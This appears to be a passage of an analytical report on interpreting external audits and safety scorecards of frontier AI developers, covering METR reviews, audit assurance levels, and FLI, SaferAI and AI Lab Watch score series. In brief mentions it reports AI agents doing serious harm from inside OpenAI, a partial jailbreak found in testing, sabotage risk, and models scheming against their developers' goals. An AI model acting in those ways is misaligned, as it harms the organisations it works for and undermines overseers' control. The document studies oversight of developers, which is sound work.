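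In one of its answers, OpenAI said that external testing finished after a period of broad internal use, so outside testers could still have influenced the public release but not the decision to let staff use the model widely. That decision matters because OpenAI's agents did serious harm from inside the company in July 2026. The index's reviewers advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. They also praised the company for working with a diverse set of outside testers, so the problem was more the timing of the tests than a lack of effort.

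Even when testers report findings before a release, the developer may not have committed to any particular response. Anthropic released Fable 5 although AISI had found a partial jailbreak and was still testing. The company may have been right that the weakness was tolerable, but it had not said beforehand what result would have made it wait. METR's review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is a better example. METR published its recommendations together with what OpenAI did about them, so readers can see which advice the company took.

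### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside audit can justify.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice in January 2026; proposed as a baseline for all leading developers |
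| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

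The scale measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, so an audit can have a high level and still find that a company is unsafe. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A conclusion about a model may be out of date within weeks if the developer updates the software around the model. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other groups that would do the auditing and so have an interest in more of it, but the levels are useful whoever does the audits.

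METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 fits AAL-1. METR tested one model and relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for confidence that its results were not misleading. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected the conclusions, and such a review was reasonable for a report not intended as robust formal oversight.

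METR's study of Anthropic falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had the access to non-public information that AAL-2 describes, and it examined the company's research as a whole instead of one model. But it worked largely from data that Anthropic had collected and selected, and it covered only one danger. The six employees now inside the company could bring later work up to AAL-2 if they use their access to check Anthropic's statements against its systems.

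Neither engagement comes near AAL-4. METR said the practices it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. An analyst should therefore treat every outside assessment to date as a check for honest mistakes, which are still the most likely kind of error.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The analyst should record who outside the company has read the full version, because a heavily redacted report is easier to trust if a regulator has seen what is missing and can act on it.

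### Anthropic at an early and a late crossing

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR published an assessment close to each event. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. The second was the acceleration study.

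| Item | Opus 4 review, October 2025 | Acceleration study, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger examined | Sabotage; the crossing concerned weapons | Automated research, the same danger as the crossing |
| Model access | Open | Open: scores from unreleased models, but no tests of METR's own described |
| Internal information | 0.5: unredacted drafts, and further evidence in writing and conversation | 1: internal data and about 15 interviews |
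| Independence | 0.5: no payment | 0.5: no payment |
| Right to publish | Open | 0.5: Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Public evidence | At least 0.5: METR describes the redactions | 0.5: most of the key evidence is missing, and METR says so |
| Effect on the decision | 0: five months after release | 0.5: five days before the declaration |

The later engagement was stronger on internal information and timing, and it dealt with the danger that Anthropic then declared. On the other items, the two engagements are equal or can't be compared. Anthropic's declaration came five days after METR's study, which suggests that the study had some influence but doesn't prove it. On the day METR published, McCandlish said Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

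The zero for the earlier review applies only to the release. METR's questions led to several revisions of the risk report, so the review improved Anthropic's account of a model already on sale.

These two crossings concern different dangers, and the improvement may not extend to the first danger. For Opus 4, outside partners saw Anthropic's full assessment of chemical and biological risks, but the public did not. By October 2026, SecureBio had published a pilot review of one Risk Report and was reviewing the weapons chapter of the next. A named reviewer with a public report is an improvement, but SecureBio is in the lowest tier, needs permission to publish, and was reviewing the August chapter two months after it came out. MCNAIR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 against the threshold for new weapons, had only public evidence.

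Anthropic gave its deepest access to a single organisation that specialises in what AI systems do on their own, while outsiders scrutinised its weapons thresholds less deeply. Scoring the company only by its best engagement with outside testers would hide this difference, so the comparison needs a separate row for each danger.

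## Read the FLI AI Safety Index as a series

METR's studies each examined one company in depth. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades many companies from outside on one scale in its AI Safety Index, which it has published four times since December 2024, so readers can compare scores across editions to look for signs that developers are responding more weakly. In the July 2026 edition, seven of the eight previously graded companies scored lower than in December 2025. Most of those drops are too small to mean anything because of how FLI produces the grades.

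### From evidence sheets to a grade

FLI's staff collect facts about each company under a few dozen indicators, such as whether it pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. Most come from public documents, and some from a survey FLI sends to the companies. The staff arrange the facts in grading sheets covering six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. A panel of independent experts reads the sheets, and each expert gives every company a grade from A+ to F in the domains they know well.

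The indicators have no fixed weights within a domain. One reviewer may care most about trials with human participants and another about outside testing, so they can read the same sheet and reasonably give different grades. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{dr}\right)$$

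Here $g_{dr}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gives in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. For Anthropic in December 2025 the six domain averages gave

$$\frac{3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74}{6} = 2.67.$$

Finally, FLI turns the number back into a letter, giving each company the highest letter whose value it has reached. B starts at 3.0, B- at 2.7, C+ at 2.3, C at 2.0, C- at 1.7, D+ at 1.3, D at 1.0 and D- at 0.7, and anything lower is an F.

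Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. In July 2026, Information Sharing had ten and Safety Frameworks had four. The two domains most relevant to threshold responses are Risk Assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, and Safety Frameworks, which covers the published policies and uses indicators from SaferAI. Together they make up a third of the score. The rest depends on things like watermarking, lobbying and whistleblower policies.

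Reviewers are supposed to grade companies against an absolute standard instead of ranking them. On the Risk Assessment scale in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a C means a serious effort with notable limitations, and a B requires very rigorous assessments with state-of-the-art methods. Because the state of the art changes, a company that ran the same tests two years later could deserve a lower grade. The scale is therefore partly a danger-adjusted standard, but readers can't tell from a score how large that part is.

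### Four editions side by side

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
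| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The next table covers the two most relevant domains, with Risk Assessment first and Safety Frameworks second. For July 2026, FLI published only letter grades for the domains.

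| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 / 1.67 | 2.50 / 2.15 | 3.18 / 2.65 | C+ / B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 / 0.90 | 2.20 / 2.00 | 3.00 / 2.55 | C+ / C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.10 / 0.80 | 1.80 / 1.50 | 2.68 / 2.45 | C+ / C |
| Meta | 1.50 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.50 | 1.18 / 1.62 | D+ / C- |
| xAI | 0 / 0.35 | 0 / 1.50 | 1.18 / 1.50 | D- / D |
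| Z.ai | 1.55 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0 | 1.50 / 0.88 | F / D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.55 | F / F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 1.00 / 0.55 | F / D- |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F / F |

The letters can mislead when a score is close to a boundary. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, and the scorecard marks this with a downward arrow. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 report gives OpenAI's earlier score as 2.31, so the fall was

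$$2.31 - 2.28 = 0.03,$$

just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind fell by 0.07, more than twice as far, but stayed within C and got no arrow.

Ranks have the same weakness. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But in December 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place scored within 0.19 points of one another, and another 0.08 points would have put Meta fourth. The fall in xAI's score from 1.17 to 0.65 is much better evidence than its drop of three places.

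An industry average is even worse, because the list of companies keeps growing. The mean of all graded companies fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026. The mean of the eight companies in both editions fell only to 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for about two-fifths of the apparent decline.

### Why seven falls are not seven pieces of evidence

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose and the other seven fell. In the two earlier intervals most companies rose, five of six in the first and six of seven in the second. If each company's score were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, at least seven falls among eight would happen with a probability of

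$$\frac{8 + 1}{2^8} = \frac{9}{256} \approx 3.5\%.$$

The eight companies' scores are not independent, because the same people graded them all at the same time from the same set of sheets. A slightly stricter panel in 2026 would have lowered every company's score, so the drop is weaker evidence of an industry-wide decline than it looks.

A small change in the panel's strictness would be enough to alter how many companies appear to have improved. If the new panel graded 0.1 points lower than the old one, adding that back to each score would leave four companies up, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and four down. Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who grades about two steps (0.7 points) lower would reduce the panel's average by 0.1.

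An analyst can't correct for a stricter panel by subtracting the average change in scores. If all the companies had become less careful, this would also remove the decline the analyst was looking for. The analyst can't tell from the grades alone whether the panel became stricter or the industry became weaker.

### What changed between editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
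|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Substantive survey responses | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence collected until | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

**Reviewers.** Only four people have served on all four panels: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the panel as largely unchanged and welcomed Robert Trager, but two of the eight earlier reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were no longer on it. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and in December 2025 three grades were enough for a domain average. With so few graders, one departure can move a domain's score a lot. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

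**Indicators.** FLI added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. The earlier changes were larger. FLI put lobbying on AI regulation in the forerunner of Information Sharing in 2024, moved it to Governance and Accountability in July 2025, and has kept it in Information Sharing since December 2025. The July 2025 reviewers gave a company's lobbying significant weight in its governance grade. When FLI moved the indicator out of that domain, Anthropic's governance score fell from 3.70 to 2.82, which lowered its overall score by 0.15. The governance score of OpenAI, which the reviewers had marked down for its lobbying, rose from 1.70 to 2.54. The reviewers also thought OpenAI's corporate restructuring had turned out better than expected, so the move may not explain the whole rise.

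**Survey participation.** Answering FLI's survey improves a company's grade in two ways. It gives reviewers more to credit, and it has been an indicator in its own right since July 2025. In 2024 FLI instead took one grade step off the transparency score of any company that did not engage. OpenAI declined that year and answered the next, and its score in that domain rose from 0.88 to 3.00. The contribution to its overall score was

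$$\frac{3.00 - 0.88}{6} \approx 0.35,$$

almost half of its total gain of 0.78. Some of that gain reflects real openness, such as a detailed specification of how its models should behave, and some reflects the departure of the lobbying indicator from the domain. In 2026 Meta answered the survey after skipping it in both 2025 editions, while xAI, which had always answered before, did not. Meta's score rose and xAI's fell.

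The Risk Assessment section used the same six indicators in July and December 2025, yet the score of every company in both editions rose, by 0.84 on average. Google DeepMind's score may have risen because its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model FLI graded it on both times, came out three days after FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July edition. DeepSeek's rise is harder to explain. FLI graded it on R1 both times, and its score went from 0 to 1.00 while FLI was still advising it to establish a risk assessment process. The December sheets explained Chinese regulation more fully, which may have made reviewers more generous. DeepSeek was back to an F in July 2026.

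This makes the 2026 results in Risk Assessment hard to interpret. Anthropic fell from 3.18 to a C+, a drop of at least 0.48, and OpenAI fell by at least 0.30. These are the leading companies' largest falls in any domain related to thresholds, and they could reflect weaker testing. But the reviewers mainly complained that no company had run trials with human participants on its flagship model and that almost none had obtained an independent review of its tests. They had made both complaints in December 2025, when they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B.

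### OpenAI's trend without Current Harms

One way to test the effect of a changed domain is to leave it out. Current Harms is the obvious candidate, since it received both of the new indicators in 2026 and has little to do with capability thresholds. For OpenAI in December 2025, the average of the other five domains was

$$\frac{6 \times 2.31 - 1.77}{5} = 2.42.$$

For July 2026 the calculation gives only a range, because FLI published OpenAI's Current Harms grade as a C, which can stand for any score from 2.00 to 2.29.

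| Edition | Overall score | Current Harms | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 1.91 |
| December 2025 | 2.31 | 1.77 | 2.42 |
| July 2026 | 2.28 | C | 2.28 to 2.34 |

Without Current Harms, the domain that was altered, OpenAI's latest fall is 0.08 to 0.14 instead of 0.03, and Anthropic's is 0.07 to 0.13 instead of 0.01. Changes in that domain's scores had offset most of the decline at both companies, so neither company's score fell because the new indicators made the test harder.

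The distortion is larger in the interval before that. OpenAI's Current Harms score dropped from 3.00 to 1.77 in December 2025. In FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed the general fall in that domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. FLI had also replaced two tests of resistance to attack with a different set of benchmarks, which may also have lowered the score. OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.21, while its average in the other five domains rose by about 0.50.

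Leaving out a whole domain also discards the indicators that stayed the same. The changed indicators can't be removed on their own because reviewers grade each domain as a whole.

### Grades and commitments that moved in opposite directions

The Safety Frameworks domain should be the part of the index most sensitive to weaker promises. Yet Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B- in the July 2026 edition, the first since the company rewrote its policy and dropped its general pause commitment. Zhu counted 56 weakened commitments and four strengthened ones in that rewrite. Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C after a revision in which Zhu counted more strengthened commitments than weakened ones.

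The reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic's change, and FLI's first recommendation to the company was to reverse it. But they also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited the company for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. A reviewer who weighs all of this can sincerely give a higher grade to a policy that requires less of the company when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's case may be similar in reverse, since the reviewers objected to unclear decision-making and the loss of its earlier pause commitments, and some of these problems predated the latest revision.

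The domain grade is therefore a judgement of a framework's overall quality, so checking whether a particular commitment has weakened requires reading the commitment itself.

FLI also acknowledges that its index relies mainly on public information, can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stronger security was half of what Anthropic promised for Claude Opus 4, but FLI says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. In July 2025, FLI warned that letting reviewers choose their own weightings may introduce inconsistencies and that its method may disadvantage Chinese companies.

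The timing of the editions also limits the index. The first edition came before any of the crossings listed earlier. The fourth edition's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so its grades do not cover Anthropic's statement on automated research or the responses to Fable 5 or OpenAI's Astra.

### Errors in the published reports

The July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text beneath the results heading. The scorecard is right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below the C+ boundary of 2.3, and FLI gave Google DeepMind a C for the same score in Information Sharing in December 2025. The report also refers to "eight companies" but names nine. It says that no company exceeded a C- in Existential Safety, which is true but odd, because the highest grade was a D+. FLI's web page for the same edition describes a scale of five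 plain letters with a maximum of 4.0, while the report uses pluses and minuses and goes up to 4.3.

Earlier editions have similar errors. DeepSeek's Current Harms grade in July 2025 is a D in one table and a D- in another, and its score of 0.85 fits the D-. None of these errors changes a score, but a reader can correct the DeepSeek grade only by checking the score. The domain scores for 2026 are missing, so a reader can't check that year's domain grades this way.

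### How large a change has to be

FLI publishes no margin of error, so an analyst has to assume one. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades for a given company typically differ from the average by 0.6, or about two steps (in technical terms, a standard deviation of 0.6). If the two editions had entirely different panels, chance differences between reviewers would produce a change in a domain score smaller than

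$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.74$$

about 95% of the time. For the overall score, an average of six domains, the figure is

$$\frac{0.74}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.30.$$

The true margins could be smaller, because most reviewers stay from one edition to the next (six of the seven in July 2026 had also graded in December 2025), and a strict reviewer who stays lowers scores in both editions. They could also be larger, because a strict newcomer is likely to lower scores in several domains. The calculation also ignores changes to the indicators and the survey, which moved individual companies' overall scores by 0.15 or more in the cases above.

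A sensible working rule is to treat a change of less than 0.3 in the overall score, or less than about 0.75 in a domain, as no detectable change. For larger changes, the analyst should still look for a dated event that explains the movement. Meta's and xAI's Safety Frameworks scores meet both conditions, since each rose from 0.35 to 1.50 in July 2025, after the company had published its first framework. DeepSeek's one-point rise in Risk Assessment is large enough, but no such event explains it.

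By this rule, only xAI's and DeepSeek's overall scores changed detectably in July 2026, falling by 0.52 and 0.55 respectively. Meta's gain of 0.22 is too small to count by itself, though its more detailed framework and its survey response make some improvement likely. Anthropic's scores in the three editions since its first crossing (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66) are indistinguishable.

That flat line is weak evidence that Anthropic's response held steady. If its Safety Frameworks grade had fallen by a full letter, its overall score would have dropped by only about 0.17 points, well inside the margin. An analyst looking for weaker responses should therefore start from the domain scores rather than the overall score.

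FLI could make the series much more sensitive with little effort. It could publish the average grades given by the four reviewers who have served on every panel, without revealing anyone's individual grades. It could also mix a few old grading sheets, with the company names removed, in with the new ones. If the panel gave last year's sheet a lower grade than it received last year, the difference would directly measure how much stricter the panel had become.

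## Read the SaferAI and AI Lab Watch scores as series

FLI's reviewers each decide how much an indicator matters, so outsiders can rarely tell why a grade changed. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish their weights and item-by-item scores, so changes are much easier to trace. SaferAI scores the promises in developers' safety frameworks, while AI Lab Watch mostly scored what developers had done. Neither offers a long series, because SaferAI changed its method after its first edition and AI Lab Watch has not been updated since September 2025.

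### How SaferAI turns a promise into a score

SaferAI checks each framework against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have individual weights and belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the developer finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and what measurable signs would show that a model has reached that level.
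- **Risk treatment:** its security, safeguards and monitoring.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits.

A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the framework meets it in full. The scores in between are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise ("we will") is supposed to score higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

For example, SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 75% on its criterion for external audits. The policy promised outside reviews of Anthropic's compliance on an "approximately annual" basis, which is a fairly firm promise. But it limited the reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the right reports without checking whether its safeguards worked.

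| Developer | Promise on outside review | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance, plus expert advice on its assessments | 90% |
| Anthropic | Roughly annual reviews of procedure only | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside validation of security controls, but no audit of whether it follows its framework | 50% |
| Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming with external parties | 25% |
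| Google DeepMind | Possible use of outside expertise | 10% |

(SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.)

The overall score is the average of the four dimensions. For Anthropic, in SaferAI's most detailed paper, this was

$$\frac{26 + 21 + 41 + 49}{4} \approx 34\%.$$

One criterion is whether a developer has a clear policy of stopping development when the required safeguards are not ready. No company scored above 50%, and the four that reached it appear to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical threshold does not cover whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". By SaferAI's own rule about discretionary language, OpenAI should have scored higher. The scale has no step between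 25% and 50% or between 50% and 75%, so promises of different strength can get the same score. Anyone studying pause commitments should read SaferAI's written reasons as well as the scores.

SaferAI also scores whether a commitment is present without judging whether it is a good one. A company can score well for defining a threshold clearly even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Anthropic's two revisions of its automated research threshold in 2026 made the threshold harder to meet but also more precise, so they could raise the company's score.

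### The editions

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. They covered six companies on a scale from 0 to 5, as TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The second edition, published on 17 July 2025, used percentages, and the detailed paper later extended the ratings to twelve companies.

| Developer | October 2024 | July 2025 | Later paper | Framework between the last two |
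|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highest of six | 35% | 34% | Version 2.2 in force throughout |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% | Unchanged |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% | Still labelled version 1.1 |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% | Version 3.0 replaced 2.0 |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% | August 2025 version replaced the February draft |

Mistral, the sixth company in the first edition, was also rated "very weak" and has not published a framework. In the later paper, G42 scored 24%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median of all twelve companies was 18%. The five companies in the table had a median of 22% in July 2025 and 21% in the paper. Comparing the 22% for five companies with the 18% for twelve would make the industry appear to decline mainly because SaferAI had added weaker frameworks.

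The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet yet. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's 34% is therefore far from full marks but closer to what its competitors had shown to be possible.

### Why the first two editions do not form a trend

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The first edition counted everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers, while the second counted only their frameworks, so the lower scores don't show that Anthropic or Google DeepMind weakened its safety practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the second edition as a review of the frameworks alone.

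SaferAI had good reasons for the change. A research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to doing something repeatedly. Companies also publish very different amounts, so counting papers could favour larger ones. But the change took credit away from some companies. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, which now earns no credit unless the practice also appears in its policy.

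Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose SaferAI scores fell, also had the most to lose from the change of scope. In July 2025, they had the two highest scores for contributions to safety research on AI Lab Watch (2025), at 68% and 56%, compared with 37% for OpenAI and 28% for Meta. This fits the idea that the change lowered their SaferAI scores, though it does not show by how much.

Some of Anthropic's fall may be real, because it rewrote its policy in October 2024 and weakened many more commitments than it strengthened. Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from other sources, reports that a SaferAI grade fell from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after that rewrite. If this refers to Anthropic and is correct, the company's score went from

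$$\frac{2.2}{5} = 44\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1.9}{5} = 38\%$$

before the second edition put it at 35%. Most of the fall would then have happened under the old method and would reflect weaker promises. The figures are unconfirmed, however, so an analyst should find SaferAI's original rating before using them.

The rises are easier to explain than the falls. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports that Meta's score rose from 14% to 22%. xAI's score rose from zero. Both companies published their first frameworks between the two ratings. A new framework improves what a company promises, but the size of the gain still depends on the change of method.

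The best way to repair the series would be to apply the current 65 criteria to the frameworks in force in October 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one, and the texts still exist. Two people could score them without seeing the later results. This would replace the first edition with a comparable baseline. It would also take far less work than the original ratings, because only three documents need scoring.

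### Comparisons that hold the method fixed

The July 2025 edition and the later paper score the same kind of document, using the same number of criteria and the same scale. SaferAI also says it keeps its method fixed over time. Comparing the two sets of scores is therefore a usable way to measure companies' promises against a fixed standard, and the scores of companies that did not change their frameworks give a rough idea of how accurate the comparison is.

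OpenAI's score stayed the same, as it should have. Anthropic's fell by one point although version 2.2 of its policy had been in force since May 2025. The detailed paper offers another clue, because it gives two different values for some governance scores (35% and 39% for OpenAI, 38% and 42% for G42). A difference of 4 points in one dimension changes the overall score by

$$\frac{4}{4} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

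An overall change of one or two points is therefore too small to mean much by itself. SaferAI had two people check every score for consistency after the first scoring, but it doesn't report how often the scorers disagreed, so there is no better estimate of the error.

xAI's fall from 18% to 16% is small but more convincing than its size suggests. SaferAI lists the criteria that xAI's new wording affected, including outside checks on its safeguards and the sharing of information with other bodies. Google DeepMind's new version also lost marks on several criteria, such as how precisely it defined its thresholds, yet its overall score stayed at 20%. Gains elsewhere, or rounding, must have hidden the losses. An analyst who looked only at overall scores would have missed the weakenings that Zhu found in that revision.

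The next comparison should be more revealing, because Anthropic's 34% in the paper is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, which removed the general pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but its report does not reproduce the scores. An analyst should take them from SaferAI's ratings website and check Anthropic's in particular.

Even that rewrite might barely change the overall score. With 65 criteria, the average one carries about 1.5% of the total. In the paper, Anthropic was the only company to score 100% for how often it tests its models, because it promised tests both at fixed times and after a given increase in computing power. It has since dropped the second trigger. Suppose this score fell to 50% and the score for stopping development fell from 50% to 10%. If both criteria had average weights, the overall score would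 fall by only

$$\frac{50 + 40}{65} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

and better scores for external review could cancel part of that. The new scores are invented, but the weakness is real: a company could give up one of its most important promises and its total would move by about as much as the scorers' own inconsistency. The scores for individual criteria are where to look.

Before comparing the two sets of scores, the analyst should check that SaferAI used the same criteria, weights and type of document for both. In the paper, SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary policy but not its Frontier Compliance Framework, because it considered the policy more comprehensive. If the 2026 update also counts the compliance framework, Anthropic could gain points for promises it had already made elsewhere.

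### What AI Lab Watch measured

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and replaced its scorecard in May 2025, announcing on the site that he had redone the content from scratch. The 2024 scores therefore come from a different measure, and comparing them with the later scores would have the same problem as comparing SaferAI's first two editions.

The new scorecard lists things a company could do to improve safety and records what public information shows about each. The scores below were up to date on 13 July 2025.

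| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
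| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** |

(Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's goals while working against them. Microsoft scored 3% overall and DeepSeek 1%.)

Four categories bear most directly on how a company responds to a dangerous ability: risk assessment, misuse prevention, security and sharing information. Together they carry 59% of the weight. Using only these, OpenAI's score is

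$$\frac{27 \times 32 + 12 \times 5 + 12 \times 0 + 8 \times 32}{59} = 20\%.$$

The same calculation gives Anthropic 28%, Google DeepMind 17%, xAI 4% and Meta less than 1%. OpenAI now ranks above Google DeepMind, and xAI above Meta, the reverse of their order in the overall scores. Including the scheming category narrows both gaps but reverses neither. Google DeepMind's second place overall thus depended on its research and planning, which matter for safety but are not responses to a model crossing a danger threshold.

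Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and said the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. Because one person made those calls, the scorecard avoided the changes of panel that affect FLI's index, but nobody else's judgement balanced his. He weighted each item by how important it "currently" was, so the weights could change as the danger changed. That suits a guide to what companies should do next, but an analyst using the scores as a series would have to keep the July 2025 weights throughout.

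His standard was also much stricter than SaferAI's in places. He gave Anthropic 12% for preventing misuse less than two months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, while SaferAI gave it 41% for risk treatment. The categories differ, so the two scores don't contradict each other. But a low percentage on either scorecard doesn't measure how much of the danger a company has left uncontrolled.

### What a discontinued series can still show

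According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and Stein-Perlman's companion site on evaluation reports was last updated two weeks earlier. A visitor in December 2026 who took the scores as current would credit companies with practices they may have dropped and miss any they have started since. When a tracker stops, the correct entry for later dates is "no data", because carrying the last score forward would create a flat line that looks like steady behaviour.

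Stein-Perlman's July 2025 scores are still useful as a baseline because they date from a few days before OpenAI's first crossing, with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's 5% for misuse prevention therefore describes the company just before it had to put its High safeguards in place. Applying the same criteria to OpenAI at its later crossings would show whether its practice had improved from that point and whether the improvement lasted.

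This would be possible only if the new scorer could reproduce the old judgements. A sensible first step is to rescore July 2025 from the documents available then. If the new scores are close to Stein-Perlman's, the scorer can extend the series to 2026. If they are far off, the scorer should keep the old scores separate and use their own figures for both dates.

FLI has continued one category, safety research, by using AI Lab Watch's list in its Existential Safety domain and adding work published since the list's last update. But research output is weak evidence of what a company does when a model crosses a threshold, so this category matters least for the comparison.

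### Why the trackers rank companies differently

All three trackers published scores in July 2025, so differences in timing can't explain much of their disagreement. The table ranks only the five companies that all three covered.

| Developer | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 5 |
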